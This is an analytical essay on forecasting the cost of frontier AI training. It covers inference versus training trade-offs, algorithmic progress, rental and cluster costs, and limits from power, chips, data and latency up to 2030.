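Whether to spend more on training or on inference depends on how much the model will be used. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as tripling inference. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run. Tripling inference adds $2 to every task. If reinforcement learning costs only 1 percent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold costs about $90 million more and breaks even after 45 million tasks. If it already costs as much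 as pretraining, the same increase costs $4.5 billion and breaks even after 2.25 billion tasks. So as reinforcement learning becomes more expensive, developers have more reason to scale inference instead and pass the cost on to users.

The cost per task already varies widely between models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, in September. Argon generated 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000, but Argon cost $1.99 per task and Astra $3.26 because Google was temporarily selling tokens at half price. At full price, Argon would cost $3.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than both and cost roughly $0.74 per task, less than a quarter of Astra's cost.

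Ord worries that such costs will persist, since they can't be spread across more users. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Costs fall because smaller models learn from the written reasoning of larger ones, and because chips and software improve. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that small models trained on larger models' reasoning seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

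Both can be right because they refer to the prices of different things. A company can buy last year's level of ability cheaply, but a company whose plan depends on having the most capable model pays the launch price each time, and the next level may again need longer reasoning. The forecaster therefore has to specify the most a customer will pay per task as well as a target score, and exclude scores that a model reached only by exceeding that limit.

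### Better algorithms and effective compute

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed performance. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from the losses of published language models, that the requirement had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. That is close to a threefold improvement each year. *Effective compute* combines this with the physical kind:

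effective compute = C × gᵗ

where C is training compute, g is the yearly gain from better algorithms, and t is the number of years since a reference date. With g equal to 3, a score that takes a $1 billion run today would take $333 million worth of compute in a year and $37 million worth in three, even if chips got no cheaper.

The same formula shows how much algorithmic progress can inflate a slope fitted to physical compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added the equivalent of another 0.48 a year. Suppose that over this period a score rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in physical compute. Only about 6 of those points came from the compute, so a developer that used ten times more chips with today's methods would gain about 6 points.

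Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count algorithmic progress twice. At 10 points per order of magnitude, gaining 50 more points takes five orders of magnitude more compute, or about seven years of growth at the old pace. The 10-point slope already assumes that algorithms keep improving over those seven years. If the forecaster then also cuts the price by a factor of three a year for algorithmic progress, the estimate will be about 2,000 times too low. The forecaster can avoid this by either fitting against physical compute and assuming that algorithms keep pace, or fitting against effective compute and applying the discount once.

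The threefold figure is disputed, partly because compute has grown as algorithms have improved. It also covers only loss on text, so it leaves out improvements in reinforcement learning and in the software around a model.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues raised a more basic objection in their 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the Epoch AI study implied for 2012 to 2023. Removing important innovations one at a time from small models explained less than a factor of 10, and other innovations from the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest appeared only at large scale. The biggest part came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute.

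Suppose a method is no better than its predecessor at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its advantage grows with the fourth root of compute. The advantage is a factor of 3 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 10 at 10²² and 32 at 10²⁴. A developer that kept enlarging its runs would record steady algorithmic progress for years from this single invention, but the progress would stop if the runs stopped growing. The two terms in effective compute are therefore not independent in this case, and a forecaster can't assume that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year if compute stalls.

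### Compute against ideas

Some prominent researchers think the largest gains no longer come from scale. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the rival company Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, since they still generalize far worse than people. Sara Hooker, who used to lead Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between compute and performance has become too unstable to plan around. She has pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, as when Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon with 180 billion.

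Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so although the model was 22 times smaller, it took only about five times less compute. That remaining gain came from better data and methods. Transformer quotes Lohn on the trade-off between improving algorithms and spending more: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Developers find better methods largely by trying them, and these experiments take up so much of their compute that they change the cost of the whole program. Transformer also quotes You on how much compute companies devote to experiments, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic on why companies need to be sure of an algorithm before they use it in a large run.

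Sutskever accepts that research needs compute, but not that it needs the largest amount available. The researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 chips for any experiment. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can identify the methods that will work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' result suggests that small experiments may miss much of a method's value. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones, but that fitting a curve to the early part of a run could reveal this. Finding their recipe still took a lot of compute, as the whole study used more than four times as much as its largest run.

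I find no measurement that settles how far ideas would slow without more chips.

A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if companies froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If so, a plan could survive a short interruption in spending, but not a decade of flat budgets.

### When AI does some of the research

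If ideas are scarce, AI that helps produce them could change the cost of everything above. How much it can help depends on the work it can't speed up. In the simplest case, described in a comment on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, half of a researcher's time goes to work other than writing code. If both halves are indispensable, even instant code can at most double the researcher's output. Time spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed number of chips limits output in the same way.

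The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

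Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the change isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On the 1.9 figure, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measurements also mainly cover well-specified tasks, on which models do best.

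Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating parts of it with people still involved. Yet by the end of November, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that DeepMind's new head attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. The October finding comes from a formal risk assessment, so it deserves more weight than an executive's explanation of a success. The two companies may also differ in how much they have gained from AI.

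The range matters more than the headline figure for the cost of reaching a fixed score. Suppose index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose also that before the acceleration, compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, and that compute has kept growing at the same rate. Better algorithms must then account for all of the extra progress.

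| Pace of progress compared with before | Implied yearly gain from algorithms | Compute cost, a year later, of a score that takes $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 times | $333 million |
| 1.1 | 4 times | $254 million |
| 1.4 | 9 times | $113 million |
| 1.9 | 34 times | $29 million |
| 2.9 | 515 times | $2 million |

The last row is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt the assumption that index points and effective compute keep a fixed relation. Reinforcement learning and longer inference can raise the index without making pretraining cheaper. A forecaster who turns METR's doubling directly into a discount on the next training run would be treating all of those gains as if they made pretraining cheaper.

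## Converting orders of magnitude into dollars

Once a plan has a target in FLOP, one formula gives its price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write it as

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the speed on the chip's data sheet, and *utilization* is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the expression in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP by it gives the number of chip-hours to pay for.

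Grok 4 is the natural starting point, since Epoch AI still listed it in September 2026 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 35 percent utilization and $2 an hour, the calculation is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 401 million chip-hours

401 million × $2 ≈ $0.8 billion

Two outside figures suggest this is about right. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 chips in March 2025. A cluster that size would take 84 days to supply 401 million chip-hours, which is a normal length for a large run. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) puts the most expensive run on record up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg counts an owner's costs instead of rent, and Cottier and colleagues found that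 rent comes to about twice as much, so $0.8 billion of rent corresponds to roughly $400 million on his measure.

### Utilization, rent and number format

Each input to the formula is uncertain by a factor of about two. Denain and Wu use a utilization range of 15 to 35 percent. They were estimating the cost of Chinese models trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, so an American developer's utilization is probably near the top of that range or above it.

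The range covers pretraining. Utilization is much lower in reinforcement learning, because most of the time goes to generating attempts, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units less busy. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, that half would cost $1.4 billion and the other half would still cost $0.4 billion, raising the total for the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion. As developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, cost estimates that assume pretraining utilization will fall further below the true cost.

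H100 rental prices have been rising. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of a one-year rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones. Shorter rentals cost more. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found H100s listed at $3.99 an hour at two smaller providers and at $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time at Amazon. A customer renting 400 million chip-hours would pay less than these listed prices, but they suggest that $2 an hour is now a good price for a large customer rather than a typical one.

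The hourly price must also be for the same chip whose speed is in the formula. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median on-demand prices for November of $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for the group that includes the H100 and some weaker chips. If $5.45 were the price of a B200, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, an H100-hour of work would cost $2.37. Using the B200's price with the H100's speed would more than double the estimate.

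The number format affects the cost as much as the rent does. Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits, and an H100's peak doubles to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use. In practice, training speeds up by less than that because the chips still wait for data. If a run achieves 35 percent of the 16-bit peak and switching to 8 bits makes it only 1.5 times faster, its utilization falls to 26 percent of the new peak. Doubling the peak in a cost estimate while leaving utilization at 35 percent assumes that the run becomes twice as fast.

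The table shows how far these choices move the result. Its last column divides the cost by 4.9, for four years of cheaper hardware.

| Number format | Utilization | Price per chip-hour | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, same prices | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 35% | $1.50 | $0.3 billion | $300 billion | $61 billion |
| 8-bit | 35% | $2.00 | $0.4 billion | $400 billion | $81 billion |
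| 16-bit | 35% | $1.50 | $0.6 billion | $600 billion | $122 billion |
| 16-bit | 35% | $2.00 | $0.8 billion | $800 billion | $163 billion |
| 16-bit | 35% | $3.00 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 trillion | $244 billion |
| 16-bit | 15% | $2.00 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 trillion | $380 billion |
| 16-bit | 15% | $3.00 | $2.8 billion | $2.8 trillion | $570 billion |

The highest cost in each column is a little over nine times the lowest, so the conversion to dollars is uncertain by almost one order of magnitude. This is much less than the factor of 500 between the estimates from a straight line and a sigmoid fitted to the same four scores. A forecaster who has time to improve only one part of the estimate should usually work on the curve.

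### How much cheaper hardware helps

Training a model with three orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4 would cost about $800 billion at fixed prices, but nobody could spend that all at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years, and chips will improve during that time.

The divisor of 4.9 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation. Over four years, that compounds to 1.49⁴, or 4.9. The estimate's 90 percent interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, which puts the final cost between $106 billion and $235 billion. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which also works out at about 49 percent a year.

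Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A company that orders chips just before a new generation arrives could miss much of the gain.

The estimate also covers only the price of the chip. A cluster needs servers, networking, buildings and power equipment, which haven't become cheaper at the same pace. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025 while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar improved by about 32 percent a year. Performance per watt improved by 34 percent a year, which implies a similar gain per dollar because Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. At 34 percent a year the divisor after four years is 3.2, and the $800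 billion run costs $249 billion instead of $163 billion. The lower rate is better for a plan that includes building the cluster.

The cost of compute also depends on who is buying it. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought two and a half times as much performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. Google designs the TPU and pays its manufacturing partners' price, while GB300 buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A company that rents chips may get no more performance per dollar for a while, as happened when the H100's price rose.

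### The cost of building the cluster

A developer that can't rent enough chips has to build the cluster or persuade someone else to build it. The capital needed depends on how fast the run has to finish. One example is the same 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, done in 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization and finished in 100 days.

1. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Dividing 5 × 10²⁹ by 8.64 million and by 0.35 gives a peak speed of 1.65 × 10²³ FLOP per second.
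2. At 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, that is 84 million H100-equivalents.
3. By November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers, which is 1.18 million per gigawatt. The run would therefore need about 71 gigawatts with today's hardware.
4. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. The total is $2.7 trillion.

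If performance per watt improves by 34 percent a year for four years and a gigawatt still costs $38 billion, the requirement falls to 22 gigawatts and $830 billion.

The $38 billion is an average with considerable variation around it. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports Foxconn's figure for Nvidia's next generation, which includes 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each. The new racks also do more work per watt, so a higher price per gigawatt doesn't necessarily make computation more expensive. But a planner who assumes the next generation's efficiency should also use its price.

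Epoch AI's $38 billion is the cost per gigawatt of power for the computers alone. The cost is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling, because part of each gigawatt never reaches a server. Multiplying a site's total power in gigawatts by $38 billion therefore overstates its cost by about a quarter.

Aschenbrenner projected a 2030 cluster with 100 million H100-equivalents, drawing 100 gigawatts and costing just over $1 trillion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, roughly a quarter of the current cost. But his price per H100-equivalent, a little over $10,000, is almost exactly what today's $32,000 becomes after four years if performance per dollar improves 34 percent a year. So his price was reasonable for that much computing capacity, and his power estimate was too high.

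### Why the cluster costs more than the run

Renting the 84 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 billion today, compared with $2.7 trillion to build the cluster. The ratio between the two sums is simple to work out when a run uses a whole cluster:

cluster cost ÷ run cost = capital cost per chip ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours in the run)

Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025, or $35,000 per chip. At $2 per chip-hour, it would take two years of continuous rental to recover that. An 84-day run at the same rate costs about $4,000 per chip, so the hardware cost nearly nine times as much as the run.

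A longer run needs a smaller cluster but the same number of chip-hours. Doubling the length from 100 to 200 days would halve the $830 billion cost of the cluster and leave the rental cost unchanged. This explains most of the wide variation in published estimates of the capital needed for a given number of FLOP.

Epoch AI's 2024 study priced the cluster for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 at "hundreds of billions of dollars". It started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training drew 27 megawatts for 72 days. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger and, if nothing else changed, would need 5,000 times the power. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would limit the increase in power to about 200 times, or 6 gigawatts for the whole site. At the current $30 billion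 per gigawatt, that comes to $180 billion.

By the method above, a cluster that can perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days would cost $330 billion, or $154 billion if the run lasts 216 days, as Epoch AI assumed. So "hundreds of billions" is still reasonable two years later, though the cluster for a seven-month run would cost closer to $100–200 billion than to $500 billion.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked in the other direction, from dollars to FLOP. They supposed the US government spent $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the economy that NASA received at the height of the Apollo program. They set aside a fifth of the $732 billion total for other costs, which left about $586 billion for hardware, and assumed that performance per dollar would rise 30 percent a year. With 40 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, the hardware could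 perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Renting the same computation at $2 per H100-hour would cost about $83 billion.

An owner's cost for a run is lower than either the rent or the capital. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning a gigawatt of computers at $8.5 billion, including electricity and the return that investors require. If the equipment lasts only three years the figure is $13 billion, and if it lasts seven it is $7 billion. For the 22-gigawatt cluster, 100 days would cost its owner about $51 billion. The same plan can therefore carry three honest prices, here for a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP four years from now:

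| What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100 days of the cluster, at its owner's cost | $51 billion |
| 100 days of the cluster, rented | $124 billion |
| The cluster | $830 billion |

### Everything but the final run

All these figures leave out the experiments, generated training data and unreleased models that come before a final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' compute spending on research and development (R&D) went to the final runs of released models.

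| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before selling shares in January 2026. The total for OpenAI is Epoch AI's own estimate. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by putting each released model's compute into the cost formula, drawing utilization and price at random from their ranges 50,000 times. They matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the models.

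The shares are less precise than they look. A single video model, Hailuo 02, might have cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, with an interval from 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't also remove the research behind those models from the total.

They expected companies trailing the frontier to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs, because they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai doesn't. The data cover only three companies, so the safest conclusion is that the final run was a minority of the spending in every case.

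These multiples are much higher than the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues gave for the compute behind a model. Cottier and colleagues counted the work that led to particular models, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did in a year, including projects unrelated to the next release. Denain and Wu also measured dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments take a larger share of the money than of the FLOP because they leave chips idle more often than a final run does. The lower range is more suitable for pricing one extra run at an existing company, and the higher one for estimating the cost of funding a company that has to find its own methods.

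If the rented run costs $124 billion, OpenAI's share of 9.6 percent implies R&D compute spending of about $1.3 trillion that year, and MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent implies about $550 billion. For a 100-day run, the year's R&D would keep nearly three clusters of the same size busy all year at OpenAI's share, and about 1.2 clusters at MiniMax's. The $830 billion cluster is therefore close to the minimum a developer would need, and R&D would leave none of its capacity for paying customers.

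Nobody knows whether the shares would stay the same at that scale. A company might run the same number of experiments and enlarge only the final run, which would raise that run's share. But experiments have to grow too if methods that work in small models can fail in large ones.

A single training run can be a small share of an AI company's spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing, for both research and serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would have cost about 8 percent of that.

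### How fast the cost has grown

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with compute growing fivefold a year while chips improve by 49 percent a year, which implies that costs grow 3.4-fold a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5 times | since 2020 |
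| Training cost | 3.5 times | Epoch AI's current estimate |
| Performance of leading clusters | 2.5 times | 2019–2025 |
| Power of leading clusters | 2.0 times | 2019–2025 |
| Hardware cost of leading clusters | 1.9 times | 2019–2025 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49 times | 2023–2025 |

Training cost can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year while the cost of the largest clusters grows 1.9-fold. It can grow faster than cluster cost only if runs last longer, use more of the cluster's chips, or spread over several sites, as Google's did for Gemini Ultra. Training Grok 4 would already have taken all of Colossus 84 days. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the rental cost of a run rose from about $80 million to $800 million, and the cost of the hardware it used rose from $800 million to $7 billion, so the two grew at nearly the same rate.

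Recent data also suggest a slower rate. Poleg finds that the most expensive known run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, which is only a doubling each year. Spending on single runs may have grown more slowly once developers turned to reinforcement learning. It is at least as likely that developers have done larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate them. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the hardware for it would cost about $8 billion to rent.

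Small differences in these rates move the dates by years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a single run would cost $233 billion, about 1 percent of US economic output in 2021. Costs across 124 systems had been growing 3.1-fold a year, and at that rate would reach $233 billion in 2032. Costs for the 25 largest systems had grown only 1.6-fold a year, partly because a few very expensive early ones, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, flattened the trend. The study's best guess, based on that slower rate, was 2040.

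It also assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $380 million, close to the owner's cost of Grok 4. If the cost instead starts from Grok 4's $0.8 billion rental in mid-2025, it reaches $233 billion in early 2030 with 3.5-fold annual growth, in late 2033 if it doubles each year, and in late 2037 with 1.6-fold annual growth. Growth of two to three times a year seems the safest assumption for planning, since it agrees with the growth of the clusters and with Epoch AI's own forecast from September 2025.

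### A plan that is wrong by a factor of twenty

Most of the common mistakes lower the cost estimate, and their effects multiply. One is counting falling chip prices twice. Suppose a planner starts from Grok 4's $0.8 billion and applies the 3.5-fold annual trend for four years, which gives $120 billion. The planner then divides by 4.9 to account for cheaper chips and gets $24 billion. But the trend already includes cheaper chips, which are why cost has grown 3.5-fold a year while compute has grown fivefold.

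The planner then sets out to raise $24 billion. After four years of fivefold annual growth, however, a training run would use 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a cluster that could finish it in 100 days would cost about $520 billion, even with four years of hardware improvements. That is more than twenty times what the planner set out to raise, and it doesn't include the cost of experiments. The planner's estimate would be even lower if it also subtracted expected savings from better algorithms, which the fitted curve already includes.

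Charging the whole $520 billion to one model overstates its cost. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt a year, the 100-day run would cost the cluster's owner about $32 billion, and the machines would remain usable for years afterward. Recovering the other $488 billion depends on whether customers would pay for that later use.

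## Checking the plan against power, chips, data and time

A planner who has priced a run also has to check that it is physically possible. Electricity, chips and training data may be scarce at any price, and parts of the computation can't go faster however many chips the developer buys. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how much of each input a single developer could get by 2030 and the largest training run it would allow. The plan can't exceed the smallest of the results:

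largest feasible run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

| Constraint | What a developer could get by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
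| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would run short first, followed by chips.

Checking a plan against the middle estimate for each constraint makes it look safer than it is. If power and chips each had a 50% chance of being sufficient for a given training run, and the two were independent, both would be sufficient only 25% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a company that invests heavily in chips will also invest in power. The study's simulation accounts for this correlation.

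### Where the six gigawatts come from

Epoch AI got its 6 gigawatts for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up the 27 megawatts behind Llama 3.1, which is 16,000 H100s at 1,700 watts each, including servers, networking and cooling:

5,000 × 27 megawatts ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

The factor of 4 assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving by 28 percent a year for six years, and the factor of 2 comes from using 8-bit numbers. The factor of 3 assumes that training runs keep getting 20 percent longer each year, going from 72 days to 216. Without these three factors, the run would draw about 135 gigawatts, more than a quarter of average US power production in 2023.

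Of the factors in the plan, a developer is most likely to give up the one for longer runs. Finishing in 100 days would take 12 gigawatts, and finishing in 72 would take 17. In a later forecast with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts. Much of the upper part of that range depends on whether developers who can't lengthen their runs build bigger clusters instead.

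### How each limit works

**Power.** US data centers had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. At 15 percent growth a year, they would have about 90 by 2030, and ordinary internet and cloud services would use 60 of those. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and could devote 80 percent of that to one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts.

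No single campus was likely to have that much power, so the run would have to span several. The sites would work on different parts of each batch of text, then combine their results before starting the next. Even over a fiber loop 11,000 kilometers long, the delay would be only about a tenth of a second per batch. The data links would have to be very fast, but adding fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

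In 2024, the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Silicon wafers were not a bottleneck, since two million H100s would use only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The study projected that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. In its middle estimate, one developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

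**Data.** The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. The study covered the shortfall with images and video, which it counted as roughly another 400 trillion tokens. This part of the estimate is weak because nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video. The data range in the table spans more than three orders of magnitude.

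Latency limits how fast a model can train, because the model has to finish learning from one batch of text before it starts on the next. Each batch passes through every layer, forward and then back, and the chips need a minimum time per layer to calculate and exchange results. Larger batches help only up to a point, after which the extra text teaches the model little.

The study's example is a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens in 233 million batches of 60 million tokens each. Over nine months, that leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough for about 850 layers at 120 microseconds per layer. A larger model would need more layers and more batches, so it couldn't finish in that time. This run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the study's headline figure, so latency is unlikely to limit training this decade.

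### The forecast at the end of 2026

The lead in AI data center power capacity has changed twice this autumn. Colossus 2 led in September with 946 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) then put Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, ahead at 1,037 megawatts in early November. By December Colossus 2 had expanded to 1,246 megawatts and regained the lead, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong.

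The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.1 after Epoch AI allowed for errors in the data. Capacity grows faster than power because each generation of chips does more computation per watt. The two rates imply that computation per watt improves by about 44 percent a year, well above the 28 percent in the 2024 study.

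In June Epoch AI predicted a pause in growth, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to trend around the turn of 2028, when two sites with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each should open. So far no other site has overtaken Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 itself has grown from 1.1 million to 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is a 34 percent rise in about five months, compared with about 60 percent if growth had followed the trend.

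Elon Musk, whose company owns the site, said in December that its power would double again within about 30 days, which would end the pause early. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) had projected 1.531 gigawatts for February 2027, based on the buildings and cooling equipment. A planner should therefore wait for satellite images before relying on 2.5 gigawatts.

Training with 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could now perform 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 216 days, about a tenth of the 2030 target. That assumes one developer gets the whole site, which three companies currently share. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the New Mexico site by the end of 2028, enough for 6.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 216 days. To reach the target, a developer would need three times that capacity by 2030, from a larger site or several linked ones. The forecast still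 looks achievable, but there is little room for delay.

Progress on chips leaves more room for growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. The 2024 study assumed 30 to 100 percent more chips each year, with each year's chips 44 percent faster, so total capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Actual growth is in the upper half of that range.

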